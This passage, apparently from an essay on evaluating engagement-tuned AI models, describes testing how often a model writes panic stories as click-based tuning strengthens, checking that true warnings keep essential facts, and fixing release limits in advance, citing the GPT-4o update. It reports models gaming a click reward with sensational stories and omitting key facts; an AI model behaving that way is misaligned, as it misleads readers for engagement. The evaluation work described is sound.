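A developer who tested only the mildest version might accept 61 panic stories as a small problem. The other rows show that the rate climbs quickly with stronger tuning, so a later update aimed at slightly more clicks could be much worse. If the rate stayed near 1% in every row, the developer would have good evidence that this audience and this reward don't favour panic stories.

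The same test has to include true warnings. The developer could give each copy a few hundred documented cases, such as product recalls and convictions for abuse, and count how often the essential facts survive. A model also fails if it writes no panic stories but leaves out essential facts, such as the name of a contaminated baby formula.

The developer should decide in advance which results would stop the release. Otherwise a model's popularity with users can outweigh the testers' doubts, as it did before the GPT-4o update. A limit such as "no more than twice the original panic rate" is somewhat arbitrary, but harder to dismiss once the click figures look good. The developer should also repeat the test after release, because an audience that has tired of dog rescues may start clicking on other stories.
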